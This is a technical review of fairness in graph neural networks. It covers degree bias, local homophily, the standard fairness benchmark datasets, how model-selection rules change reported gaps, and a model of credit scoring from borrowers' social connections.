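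When the average includes the person's own value, the graph improves accuracy for everyone, but far more for well-connected people. As before, assuming independence exaggerates the effect. With a correlation of 0.3 between contacts, a lender using only contacts would misjudge 35% of people with two contacts and 30% of those with fifty.

Researchers call this pattern degree bias. *CAFIN* (Arun, Aanegola and colleagues, 2023) tested GraphSAGE, a widely used GNN, on a graph of 7,126 users of the streaming site Twitch and found that its accuracy rose by about half a percentage point with each additional connection a user had. *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025), a survey, measures degree bias by how much the average prediction loss varies between nodes with different numbers of connections. This measure doesn't show whether nodes with fewer connections have larger losses, so it needs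 to be read alongside the losses themselves.

### Where degree bias comes from

Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, surveyed 38 papers and found 11 explanations, many of them poorly tested and some contradictory. They then derived an upper limit on the probability of error. Take a node's margin to be its score for the correct class minus its score for a wrong one. If the margin is positive on average, then

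$$P(\text{error}) \le \frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{(\text{average margin})^2}{\text{variance of the margin}}.$$

In the example above, $R$ is $0.09d$ with contacts only, so the limit is 85% for two contacts and 18% for fifty. The actual error rates are 34% and 1.7%. Subramonian and colleagues show that the limit tends to be lower for high-degree nodes. This does not guarantee a lower error rate, so their claim to have proved that these nodes tend to have a lower probability of error is too strong.

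A second theorem guarantees a larger $R$ when a node's neighbourhood points more consistently to the correct class, and when random walks from the node are less likely to end at the same place. Two one-step walks from a person with $d$ contacts have a $1/d$ chance of ending at the same place. In a one-layer network that also uses the person's own features, the guarantee is proportional to $1/(1+1/d)$. This factor rises only from 0.67 with two contacts to 0.98 with fifty, because additional contacts do not reduce the noise in the person's own features.

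Having more contacts improves accuracy more when those contacts tend to share the person's outcome, which is why high local homophily strengthens degree bias. If only six in ten contacts shared a person's outcome, the lender in the example would misjudge 44% of people with two contacts and 24% of those with fifty. If five in ten did, contacts would provide no information and the error rate would be 50% for everyone.

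Subramonian and colleagues tested three types of GNN on eight networks of documents, researchers, products and Wikipedia pages, with ten random starts each. In six of the networks, high-degree nodes generally had lower test loss. The exceptions were the Wikipedia networks chameleon and squirrel, where linked pages usually have different levels of traffic, so having more neighbours does not make a page's level easier to predict. Such heterophily, where linked nodes tend to differ, doesn't always have this effect. If there are only two classes and nodes reliably link to the opposite class, a GNN can learn to predict the opposite of the neighbours' class.

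The results support the most common explanation, proposed in 21 of the 38 papers, that the neighbourhoods of nodes with few connections contain too little information or too much noise. They also support the idea that well-connected nodes benefit from being close to more labelled training examples. They cast doubt on the claim that GNNs cannot distinguish nodes with different numbers of connections, since the GNNs reached the highest training accuracy possible for their design, often close to 100%.

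The analysis also helps reconcile two contradictory explanations. According to some papers, the representations of high-degree nodes cluster more tightly; according to others, they vary more. Compared with high-degree nodes, low-degree nodes have more scattered representations under plain averaging, but less scattered ones that lie closer to the boundary between classes under a GCN's square-root weighting. In both cases, low-degree nodes are more likely to be misclassified. A GCN may also correct its errors on low-degree nodes more slowly, so more of those errors may remain if training stops early.

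The theory covers simplified networks without activation functions, and none of the eight graphs contains borrowers or patients. A later paper, *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025), also reports higher misclassification rates for low-degree nodes. But when GNNs predict new links, low-degree nodes often do better, according to earlier work cited in *Networked Inequality* (2023).

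### Connections to people with different outcomes

Most research on unusual neighbourhoods computes local homophily from outcomes, so a reliable borrower has low local homophily if most of her contacts would default, whatever their race or sex. In the lender's example, if eight in ten of her contacts would default, their average is expected to be −0.3. A lender using only her contacts wrongly refuses her 66% of the time if she has two contacts, 83% if she has ten and 98% if she has fifty, because the average of more contacts varies less around −0.3, a value that leads to refusal.

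If most people in the training data resemble their contacts, a graph neural network learns to rely on contacts when making predictions. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how this affects everyone else. Its theory links error to differences between test and training nodes in local homophily (the share of a node's neighbours that have its label) and in features after aggregation. The paper compared a GCN, which uses connections, with an MLP, which ignores them, on two citation graphs, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. The GCN was more accurate on nodes whose neighbours mostly shared their label, and less accurate where at most 40% did.

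Another, harsher test trained networks only on nodes with the graph's usual pattern of connections and evaluated them on the others. The test nodes had mostly unlike neighbours in PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, and mostly similar ones in chameleon and squirrel.

| Graph | GCN accuracy, random split | GCN accuracy, unusual nodes | MLP accuracy, unusual nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 89% | 51% | 68% |
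| ogbn-arxiv | 73% | 35% | 33% |
| Chameleon | 75% | 43% | 35% |
| Squirrel | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The GCN's accuracy fell sharply in every graph, but the plain MLP, which ignores the graph, beat it only on PubMed. Ignoring connections therefore doesn't necessarily improve predictions for people a GCN judges poorly. The test also exaggerates the problem for most real systems, because their training data would include at least some people with unusual connections.

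These results do not show whether such nodes are hard to classify because they are rare or because their neighbours are unlike them. *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) addressed this in a preregistered study of six GNNs and an MLP on five datasets, with 30 training runs for each combination. The study compared accuracy on all test nodes with accuracy on nodes that shared a label with fewer than a quarter of their neighbours. These nodes made up 14% of PubMed, where the GCN was 37 percentage points less accurate on them than on all test nodes, and 18% of ogbn-arxiv, where the gap was 52 points.

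The MLP was also less accurate on these nodes, by 21 and 27 points, even though it doesn't use the graph. More than half of the GCN's shortfall therefore appears without aggregation, presumably because papers that cite outside their subject also have less typical content. A borrower with unusual contacts may also have an unusual credit file. Someone who compared a GNN's errors across neighbourhoods without an MLP baseline would wrongly attribute the whole shortfall to the graph.

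Rarity alone did not explain the errors. In graphs where nodes usually have neighbours unlike themselves, the nodes with similar neighbours were not consistently harder to classify. In one graph of Amazon products, the GCN was 44 points more accurate on nodes with similar neighbours. When Ness and colleagues rewired edges to give nodes more neighbours that shared their label, performance improved even where such nodes were rare.

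They also found that aggregation often preserves the necessary information. On PubMed, they froze the GCN's graph layers and retrained only the layers after them, giving more weight to neighbourhood types with larger errors. This achieved 89% of the improvement they got from retraining the whole network the same way. Improving predictions for unusual nodes often made predictions for the others worse.

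Degree and local homophily also interact. *Glance for Context* (2025) compared GNNs with language models and found performance differences of up to about 30% when it sorted nodes by both properties, compared with 10% on PubMed when it sorted them by homophily alone.

### Unusual neighbourhoods and gaps between groups

Loveland and Koutra, in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, connect these neighbourhoods to sensitive attributes. Their theorem considers a simple network whose training data always pair one outcome with one group. It then compares two new people who have the same outcome and the same local homophily but belong to different groups. Write $h$ for the homophily of the whole graph, $d$ for the number of contacts and $\alpha$ for the difference between these people's local homophily and $h$. Relative to the case where $\alpha$ is zero, the expected difference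 between their scores is

$$\frac{1+d(2h+2\alpha-1)}{1+d(2h-1)}.$$

Loveland and Koutra conclude that the difference grows as people depart further from the graph's usual level of homophily, but their formula does not support this in general. With $h = 0.8$ and ten contacts, the ratio is 1 at the usual level, 0.14 for people with a local homophily of 0.5, and −0.71 for those with 0.2, so the difference first shrinks and then reverses. The theorem still shows that two groups can fare differently in different parts of a graph, so a gap measured over the whole graph can hide larger gaps in particular neighbourhoods.

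Loveland and Koutra built three benchmarks from real networks. They tested seven GNNs, four of them with a fairness correction, first on nodes with the same mix of local homophily as the training data and then mainly on nodes whose local homophily was rare in training. They trained each model three times and subtracted the MLP's results from those of the GNNs.

| Graph | Prediction | Sensitive attribute | GCN accuracy minus MLP accuracy, usual nodes | Same, rare nodes | Average change in demographic parity gap |
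|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers, 11,758 crowd workers | Ban from platform | Language | +6 points | −3 points | +8.6 points |
| Pokec, 69,949 users | Occupation | Gender | +2 points | +2 points | +13.6 points |
| Penn94, 7,016 Facebook users | College major | Gender | +2 points | 0 | −3.4 points |

The crowd workers provide the clearest evidence of unequal accuracy among people. Two other networks did even worse on that data, falling from 10 and 8 points above the MLP to 11 and 12 points below it. On Pokec, the GCN's accuracy relative to the MLP did not change. Its demographic parity gap was 34 points smaller than the MLP's on usual nodes but only 22 points smaller on rare ones, so it lost part of its advantage.

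Loveland and Koutra describe a nearly linear relationship between unfairness and the difference between training and test neighbourhoods, but their three graphs are too few to establish one. Their tests on rewired graphs are more informative. When most nodes had similar neighbours, testing on those with unlike neighbours raised the demographic parity gap by an average of 8.8 points. In the opposite case, the gap fell by 5.4 points. This fits Ness and colleagues' finding that unlike neighbours cause more trouble than rarity does.

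### When individual errors become group harms

A lender can treat people with the same number of contacts identically and still misjudge one group more often than another. Suppose 70% of newcomers to a city but only 20% of established residents have two contacts in the lender's files, and everyone else has fifty. At the error rates in the first table, with people's own values included, the lender misjudges 19% of newcomers and 6% of residents.

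A minority can also be misjudged when its members have as many contacts as everyone else. Suppose 10% of applicants belong to a recently arrived minority, half of each group would repay, and everyone has ten contacts. Majority members met their friends through jobs that affect their finances, so eight of their ten contacts share their outcome. Minority members mostly know majority members they met through assigned housing, and only five of their ten contacts share their outcome.

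| | Own value only | Own value and ten contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority misjudged | 31% | 15% |
| Minority misjudged | 31% | 44% |
| All applicants misjudged | 31% | 18% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 29 points |

The lender would probably consider the graph a success, because total errors fall by almost half. The lender still approves 50% of each group, so comparing approval rates would not reveal a problem. But it now approves 85% of reliable majority applicants and only 56% of reliable minority applicants. The minority is too small to influence the learned weights much, and its members would be better off if the lender ignored their contacts.

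Disadvantaged groups have fewer connections in some networks but not in others. In a network built from Dutch population registers, *The anatomy of a population-scale social network* (2022) found that people with higher household incomes had more connections at every age, with particularly large differences between the lowest income bands. This is partly because people without jobs have no colleagues. The evidence for minorities is mixed. *Minority representation and fairness in network ranking* (2025) reviews research in which homophily could lead to either too many or too few majority members among the best-connected nodes. It also cites a 2021 study that found too few minority members at both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

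None of this evidence measures degree in a graph that a lender or hospital uses. In a constructed graph, degree depends on how the researcher defines similarity. If an edge requires a minimum similarity, people with uncommon records will have few edges. If each person is instead joined to a fixed number of nearest matches, differences in degree will be much smaller. Studies of degree bias rarely show whether it harms disadvantaged groups, because their graphs usually lack sensitive attributes. Arun and colleagues therefore compared nodes above and below the median degree. To show that degree bias harms a disadvantaged group, researchers would need to report degree, error and group membership for the same people.

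## Do experiments show that using the graph makes predictions less fair?

On graphs of real relationships, a GCN tends to be a few percentage points more accurate than an MLP baseline, and its fairness gaps are often slightly larger. The biggest increases in unfairness come from constructed graphs, where much of the effect depends on how researchers built the graph and chose the final model. These results support a weaker claim than researchers usually make. As late as October 2026, Kariotakis and Konar cited earlier studies as having shown that "message passing amplifies such topology bias".

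Testing that claim requires an MLP baseline, which papers often leave out. In 2024, Qian and colleagues included one for the six datasets used most often in this research.

### The six standard datasets

| Dataset | People | Meaning of an edge | Sensitive attribute | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 clients of a German bank | Similar credit accounts | Gender | Good or bad credit risk |
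| Bail | 18,876 defendants released on bail in the US, 1990–2009 | Similar criminal records and demographics | Race | New crime after release |
| Credit | 30,000 credit card users | Similar spending and payments | Age, up to 25 or over | Default on the next payment |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 users of a Slovak social network | Friendship | Region | Field of work |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users of the same network | Friendship | Region | Field of work |
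| NBA | 403 basketball players | Contact on Twitter | US or other nationality | Salary above the median |

The first three are constructed graphs. Descriptions of Bail are often muddled. *Grad2Fair* (2026), for example, describes the task as predicting whether defendants are on bail, although everyone in the data was released. The Pokec outcome crudely merges many fields of work into two classes, which Qian and colleagues criticise as an oversimplification.

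### What happened when the GCN replaced the MLP

Qian and colleagues trained each network five times with different random seeds. The table gives averages and standard deviations, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy | MLP demographic parity gap | GCN demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.36 ± 1.35 | 71.52 ± 1.17 | 7.25 ± 6.35 | 36.67 ± 11.62 |
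| Bail | 88.13 ± 0.62 | 84.49 ± 1.26 | 0.76 ± 0.54 | 7.43 ± 0.91 |
| Credit | 76.91 ± 1.94 | 73.58 ± 0.84 | 2.26 ± 4.51 | 11.47 ± 1.56 |
| Pokec-z | 65.18 ± 1.06 | 69.36 ± 0.21 | 2.76 ± 0.72 | 4.76 ± 1.00 |
| Pokec-n | 67.42 ± 0.36 | 70.15 ± 0.46 | 6.57 ± 1.14 | 7.84 ± 0.76 |
| NBA | 67.32 ± 0.56 | 72.02 ± 0.70 | 4.00 ± 0.92 | 2.03 ± 0.86 |

On the constructed graphs, the GCN was at best as accurate as the MLP, and its gaps were much larger. On the three real networks, it was 3 to 5 points more accurate than the MLP, and its gap was slightly larger on two and smaller on the third.

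The accuracy difference on German is well within the noise, and the 1.27-point rise in the gap on Pokec-n probably is too, since it is only about twice its standard error. The 2-point changes on Pokec-z and NBA are larger than random seeds would easily explain, but the standard deviations don't reflect the chance involved in who ended up in the test set. Only about a quarter of the NBA players come from outside the United States, so a different prediction for one or two of them can move the gap by 2 points. In the copy of Pokec-z used in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025), fewer than 7,000 of the 67,796 users have both a recorded region and a recorded field of work. If a quarter of those are in the test set, each gap has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, although testing both networks on the same users cancels some of that error when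 the gaps are compared.

With the graph, the equal opportunity gap rose from 1.90 to 5.05 points on Pokec-z, from 8.67 to 11.64 on Pokec-n and from 0.78 to 3.32 on NBA. The increases on Pokec-z and NBA cast doubt on Qian and colleagues' conclusion that the graph adds little visible bias on those two datasets. On Bail, the gap barely changed, from 4.42 to 4.31, even though the demographic parity gap grew by almost 7 points. The recorded outcomes of the two racial groups on Bail differ by 7.5 points, so the GCN, which uses the graph, roughly reproduced the difference in the records, while the predictions of the MLP, which doesn't, differed less between the groups.

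### Graphs made from tables

The three constructed graphs come from Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*. They began with ordinary tables that had one row per person, measured the distance between pairs of rows, and converted it to a similarity, presumably as

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{1+\text{distance}}$$

The researchers calculated the similarity between two people as 1/(1 + distance). The printed formula has "min" in place of the distance, apparently short for Minkowski, the type of distance they used. They then joined two people if their similarity reached a set share of the maximum similarity: 80% for German, 60% for Bail and 70% for Credit. If the most similar pair has identical rows, the maximum is 1, so an edge in German requires a distance of at most 0.25, whereas one in Bail allows up to 0.67.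 A different threshold would have produced a different graph of the same people.

Such edges add little information because they are computed from features the MLP already has. A client's neighbours are people whose rows are similar to hers, so averaging their rows roughly reproduces her own. By contrast, a lender that looks up an applicant's phone contacts learns about repayments that are not in the applicant's file.

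In the German dataset, the edges contain almost no information about credit risk. Label homophily is 0.59, and random edges would give 0.58 because 70% of clients are good risks. Sensitive homophily is 0.81, well above the 0.57 that random edges would give. Gender was one of the attributes in the rows, so clients of the same gender were more similar. Averaging over neighbours therefore preserves more information about gender than about repayment, which fits the GCN's equal accuracy and much larger gap.

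These graphs can't show how a real social network would affect predictions. Their homophily comes from a distance formula and a threshold, not from people choosing friends, attending segregated schools or moving to neighbourhoods where few people have bank accounts.

### How the choice of the final model changes the result

A model's predictions change during training, so researchers save a version after each pass through the data and choose one by its results on a validation set, a group of people kept out of training. Fairness researchers have to weigh accuracy against the gaps when they choose, and they do so in different ways. Qian and colleagues compared three rules for choosing a version, using NIFTY, Agarwal and colleagues' fairness-aware method, on the German dataset. One rule uses AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good risk gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad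 one.

| Rule for choosing the final version | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps among versions above preset accuracy and AUC thresholds | 69.2% | 2.58 | 0.63 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2% | 8.16 | 4.62 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.6% | 5.55 | 1.02 |

The choice of rule alone can triple the demographic parity gap. According to Qian and colleagues, the NIFTY paper used the second rule for NIFTY and the third for FairGNN, a competing method, so its comparison did not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the rule.

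The rule can also change which method looks fairer. On the NBA dataset, the plain MLP has a demographic parity gap of 4.00 points. FairGNN looks fairer than the MLP under the first rule, with a gap of 1.78, but less fair under the second, with a gap of 6.98. Under the third rule, FairGNN's gap is zero because it predicts that no player earns more than the median. That version has the highest AUC of the three FairGNN versions and an accuracy of 48%.

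Even the effect of the rules is inconsistent. When Qian and colleagues compared the rules again, using NIFTY on the German dataset, the demographic parity gaps were 1.67, 1.09 and 6.86, so the second rule went from worst to best. They report no standard deviations for either comparison.

They propose a single selection rule for all methods and use it for the MLP and GCN results above. The rule considers only versions whose accuracy, AUC and F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false positives) reach 90–95% of their best validation values, then picks the one with the smallest sum of the two gaps. As printed, the procedure always continues down to the 90% threshold, so the higher thresholds make no difference.

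This rule can favor a network that makes the same prediction about everyone. Such predictions have gaps of zero, and when one outcome is common they also have high accuracy and a high F1 score. Based on the published averages, this appears to have happened on Credit. The MLP's mean demographic parity gap is 2.26, with a standard deviation of 4.51, about twice the mean. Five non-negative numbers can have that ratio only if four of them are zero, assuming the standard formula that divides by the number of runs. The accuracy figures fit the same pattern, with four runs at 77.9% and one at 73.0%. Since 77.9% of users in the data did not default, the MLP almost certainly predicted in four of its five runs that nobody would default.

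In the remaining run, the MLP's gap was 11.3 points, almost the same as the GCN's average of 11.47, and its accuracy was also similar. This is only one run, but it removes most of the evidence that the graph made predictions on Credit less fair.

German has a milder version of the problem. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the MLP approved roughly 92% of clients and the GCN roughly 72%. When a model refuses fewer clients, the largest possible gap between groups is smaller. If the MLP's gap grew in proportion to its refusal rate, it would be about 24 points at the GCN's refusal rate, much closer to the GCN's 36.67 but still below it. Bail doesn't have this problem, because the MLP's accuracy of 88% is far above the 62% it would get from always predicting the more common outcome.

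### Datasets designed to need the graph

Qian and colleagues proposed seven replacements for the standard datasets. They generated two artificial graphs, Syn-1 and Syn-2, in which they set the probability of each type of edge. They also edited the three constructed graphs and collected two new networks from Twitter.

| Dataset | Accuracy, MLP → GCN | Demographic parity gap, MLP → GCN | Equal opportunity gap, MLP → GCN |
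|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 78.8% → 87.0% | 1.76 → 10.97 | 4.35 → 10.37 |
| Syn-2 | 71.0% → 79.0% | 10.52 → 22.04 | 7.57 → 24.09 |
| New German | 71.4% → 82.1% | 7.25 → 24.52 | 3.28 → 6.20 |
| New Bail | 88.1% → 92.2% | 0.76 → 9.99 | 4.42 → 4.45 |
| New Credit | 76.9% → 82.6% | 2.26 → 16.86 | 1.78 → 24.27 |
| Sport | 66.9% → 95.2% | 30.44 → 81.13 | 9.00 → 3.46 |
| Occupation | 78.6% → 81.7% | 21.43 → 25.24 | 13.08 → 16.04 |

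The GCN was more accurate and had a larger demographic parity gap on all seven datasets. But Qian and colleagues had designed the datasets to require that the graph both help prediction and amplify bias. The results therefore show that a graph can do both at once, not how often this happens.

The edited graphs are especially artificial. For New German, Qian and colleagues removed 4,000 edges between men with good credit and men with bad credit, then added 2,500 between people of the same gender and credit rating. These edits use the credit ratings that the model is meant to predict, so the edges now contain part of that information. A lender could not build such a graph for new applicants because their outcomes are not yet known.

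The Twitter networks are more realistic. Sport contains 3,508 athletes, with edges for who follows whom. The task is to predict from their tweets and connections whether they play basketball or baseball, and race is the sensitive attribute. About 92% of the white athletes but only 7% of the black athletes in the data play baseball, so even a perfect predictor would have a demographic parity gap of about 85 points. The GCN's gap of 81 points comes mostly from its 95% accuracy, and its equal opportunity gap is smaller than the MLP's, so it would be a mistake to call this result an increase in unfairness.

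The Occupation dataset has 6,951 users who work in computer science or psychology, and its sensitive attribute is gender. Both fairness gaps are 3 to 4 points larger for the GCN than for the MLP, similar to the changes in the equal opportunity gap on Pokec and NBA.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues compared graph models with models that ignore the graph. For each model, they chose the most accurate version whose validation gap was below 20 points. They used NBA, smaller samples of Pokec, and two graphs constructed by joining each person to ten similar people. One was a new German graph, with age as the sensitive attribute. The other was Compas, which covers 6,172 American offenders, with race as the sensitive attribute and reoffending within two years as the outcome.

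| Dataset | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy | MLP demographic parity gap | GCN demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.8% | 67.6% | 18.07 | 0.81 |
| Compas | 67.0% | 65.9% | 20.42 | 29.96 |
| Pokec-n | 62.3% | 69.0% | 0.74 | 9.74 |
| Pokec-z | 66.7% | 67.9% | 3.07 | 2.33 |
| NBA | 64.4% | 61.4% | 0.05 | 0.00 |

On German, the GCN looks far fairer than the MLP, the reverse of what Qian and colleagues found. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues explain that most models on this dataset "collapse to the mode", meaning that they predict the majority class for nearly everyone. Several have an accuracy of exactly 71.2% and a gap of zero. Two standard GNNs have an accuracy of only 28.8%, which is what a model gets by assigning everyone to the minority class. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues suggest that the artificial graph may be the cause, but logistic regression, which doesn't use the graph,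 collapsed in the same way. On NBA, the GCN predicted that no player earns more than the median, so its gap of zero is meaningless too.

On the remaining datasets, the GCN's gap was larger than the MLP's, by about 10 points on Compas and 9 points on Pokec-n. But logistic regression, which also doesn't use the graph, had gaps of 33 and 9 points on the same data, so switching between graph-free models can change the gap as much as adding the graph does. Averaged over all five datasets, the gaps are 8.6 points for the GCN and 8.5 for the MLP.

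Sasaki's benchmark has no MLP, so it can't isolate the effect of the graph, but it gives a better estimate of how much the fairness gaps depend on the selection rule. Sasaki combined eight training methods, four types of GNN and three rules for selecting the final version of the model. On Bail and Credit, the selection rule accounted for 38% of the variation in the demographic parity gap and 49% of the variation in the equal opportunity gap. On the Pokec graphs, the shares were 15% and 30%.

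Sasaki also built three much larger graphs of notable people from online encyclopaedic databases. The largest, from Wikidata, has 1.1 million people, and the task is to predict who is a politician. An ordinary GCN had a gender gap of only 2 points on this graph, although 77% of the men with a recorded outcome are politicians, compared with 21% of the women. Its accuracy was 67.1%, almost the same as labelling everyone a politician would give, so larger graphs evidently don't prevent this problem.

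Even an unmodified GCN can give very different results on datasets with the same name. On Credit, Sasaki reports a demographic parity gap of 3.8 points, while *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) reports 11.7. Sasaki's copy of Credit has 304,754 edges, compared with 1.4 million in the version Qian and colleagues tested.

### Do researchers still use the criticised datasets?

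Researchers still use these datasets, sometimes while repeating the criticism of them. Sasaki describes Credit and Bail as "essentially tabular data" but includes both in the benchmark. In *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, Nasiri (2025) cites Qian and colleagues' objections and still lists German and Credit as suitable data, but plans to use their methods to generate better graphs.

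Other papers don't mention the problem where they introduce the data. *Grad2Fair* tests its method on Bail, Credit and the two Pokec graphs, and describes all four as real-world datasets. *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025) uses all the standard datasets, but does explain that the edges in German, Bail and Credit express similarity. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) lists an edge in Credit as a "credit relationship", which most readers would take to mean loans or payments between people.

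The sensitive attributes also vary. That paper and *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) use gender for Pokec, whereas Qian and colleagues use region. Pokec friendships follow region very closely, and there is no reason to expect the same for gender, so the gaps that different papers report on Pokec may not be comparable.

### How often, and when, the graph itself adds unfairness

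The best available count comes from Qian and colleagues, who tested five graphs of real relationships. The GCN was more accurate than the MLP on all five. Its demographic parity gap was larger on four, although the increase on Pokec-n may be noise and the increase on Sport mostly reflects better predictions. Its equal opportunity gap was also larger on four, by about 3 points each time, which is the most consistent sign of harm but may not be robust. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used smaller Pokec samples and found slightly smaller error-based gaps for the GCN than for the MLP, though the differences were within the noise. None of these networks consists of borrowers or patients.

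The demographic parity gap is most likely to grow when connections help to predict an outcome that already differs between groups. Sasaki's results fit this. On the three encyclopaedic graphs, combinations of method, network and selection rule that predicted better, as measured by AUC, also tended to have larger gaps (correlations of 0.68 to 0.87). On the Pokec graphs, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.38. A larger demographic parity gap is not necessarily unfair.

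The case for blaming the graph is stronger when the gap in errors grows and accuracy does not. Qian and colleagues' results on German come closest to this pattern. The equal opportunity gap rose from 3 to 29 points with no gain in accuracy, and the graph's edges tended to link people of the same gender but carried almost no information about credit risk. Some of that rise is due to the MLP's high approval rate. The condition derived earlier for when averaging widens a gap correctly predicts an increase on German but wrongly predicts a decrease on Bail, so homophily and degree alone don't reliably predict whether the gap will widen.

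The demographic parity gap also depends on the type of GNN. When Agarwal and colleagues trained five types on German, the gap ranged from 15 points to 42, and the GCN had the largest. On Bail, GraphSAGE, which keeps a person's own features separate from the neighbours' average, had a gap of 1.8 points against the GCN's 8.5, and it predicted better. On Credit, however, GraphSAGE had the largest gap of the five, at 15.7 points against the GCN's 10.8.

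## What happens when a lender judges borrowers by their connections?

A lender that considers connections can give different scores to two people with identical financial records. In theory, such scores can be more accurate than scores based on personal records alone. Phone records show that the debts of a person's contacts help to predict default. But in a study of 22,000 credit card customers, the contacts' debts did not improve the predictions once the model included the customers' own bank data and phone use.

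### Identical records, different scores

*Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) models this practice mathematically. Each person $i$ has a true creditworthiness $x_i$, which the lender cannot observe. People meet at random, and two people who meet become friends with probability $e^{-(x_i-x_j)^2/2}$. This probability is 1 if they are equally creditworthy, 0.61 if they differ by one point and 0.01 if they differ by three. For each person, the lender sees a signal $y_i$, such as a credit record, which equals $x_i$ plus a random error with variance $1/c$, so a larger $c$ means a more reliable signal.

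The model assumes a large population in which any two people are unlikely to meet and creditworthiness varies so widely that the lender starts with almost no idea of anyone's value. For an applicant with $n$ friends, the lender's best estimate is then

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{\rho_i}\Big(c\,y_i + \frac{c}{c+1}\sum_{j} y_j\Big), \qquad \rho_i = c + \frac{c}{c+1}\,n,$$

where the sum runs over the applicant's friends. The quantity $\rho_i$ is the precision of the estimate, meaning one divided by the variance of its error. A friend's signal counts for less than the applicant's own because friends are only roughly alike. With $c = 1$, the estimate simplifies to $(2y_i + \sum_j y_j)/(2+n)$.

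| Friends | Weight on own signal | Weight on each friend's signal | Typical error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0.41 |

Suppose two applicants each have a signal of 0 and one friend. The first applicant's friend has a signal of +3, so the applicant gets a score of +1. The second applicant's friend has a signal of −3, so that applicant gets −1. Wei and colleagues convert scores into repayment probabilities with the formula $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, which gives 73% for the first applicant and 27% for the second. In their model, a lender that only needs to break even, and could earn nothing elsewhere, would charge the first applicant 37% interest and the second 272%.

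The 24-year-old in the opening example has three contacts who have missed payments. If her own signal is +1 and theirs are −2, −2 and −1, her score is −0.6. Her own record is good, but the lender's estimate of her chance of repaying falls from 73% to 35%.

The same arithmetic can create a gap between groups. Suppose two applicants, one from each group in the earlier averaging example, both have signals of 0 and ten friends, eight of them from their own group. Their expected scores are +0.25 and −0.25, and the difference is due only to their group membership. Wei and colleagues warn that network scores could discriminate by race, sex or other protected characteristics if those characteristics are correlated with both creditworthiness and friendship, but their model does not include such groups.

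### When is a friend's record good evidence?

In this model, friends' records are informative because people choose friends whose creditworthiness is close to their own. Chetty and colleagues found that real friendships also depend on who attends the same school or lives nearby.

This greatly affects how much weight friends' records should get. Suppose people befriend anyone in their district, regardless of creditworthiness, and creditworthiness within a district has a standard deviation of 1. The lender can then learn a good deal about the district from ten friends' records, but nothing more about the applicant. With $c = 1$, the best estimate gives her own record a weight of 55%. A lender that wrongly applied Wei and colleagues' formula would give it only 17%. Even the correct estimate penalises reliable people from poor districts for where they live, and this error would make the penalty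 far too heavy.

The model also assumes that errors in different people's records are independent. If credit records understate a whole group's reliability by one point, the signals of an applicant and of friends from the same group are all one point too low. Averaging them does not remove the error, but the formula still assigns greater confidence to the result with each additional friend.

### The same kind of averaging as in a GNN

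Wei and colleagues also derive scores for a lender that can see a whole network. Their solution is equivalent to requiring that each person's score satisfy

$$\mu_i = \frac{c\,y_i + \sum_{j}\mu_j}{c + d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the person's number of friends. Each score is a weighted average of the person's own signal and their friends' scores, which depend in turn on those of the friends' friends. The lender can find the scores by starting with everyone's own signal and applying the formula repeatedly.

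For two friends with signals of 0 and 3, and with $c = 1$, the first round gives both a score of 1.5. The second gives 0.75 and 2.25, the third 1.125 and 1.875, and the scores settle at 1 and 2. The first round matches what a GCN layer would compute for this pair before applying its learned weights. A second GCN layer would average 1.5 with 1.5, so the two people would remain indistinguishable. The lender's formula avoids this by including each person's original signal in every round. Its weights are also fixed by the model's assumptions, whereas a GNN learns its weights from past cases.

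As in a GNN, people beyond a borrower's immediate contacts affect the score. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a person has three friends who do not know each other. With $c = 1$, each friend's score depends 60% on their own signal, 20% on the central person's and 20% on the other two friends' (10% each).

### What borrowers do when friends affect their scores

If friends affect credit scores, people have a reason to choose their friends differently. In an extended version of the model, people value both friendship and a high score, so they reject some potential friends who are less creditworthy than they are. Because a friendship needs both people's consent, the more creditworthy person effectively decides. People end up with fewer friends, who are more like themselves, and the network becomes more fragmented.

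The effect on accuracy can go either way, because each friend's record becomes more informative but the lender has fewer of them. Write $\lambda$ for how selective people are, with $\lambda = 1$ if they ignore their scores, and $N$ for the average number of friends they would then have. The average number of friends falls to $N/\sqrt{\lambda}$, and the average precision of the scores is

$$c + N\,\frac{c\sqrt{\lambda}}{c+\lambda}.$$

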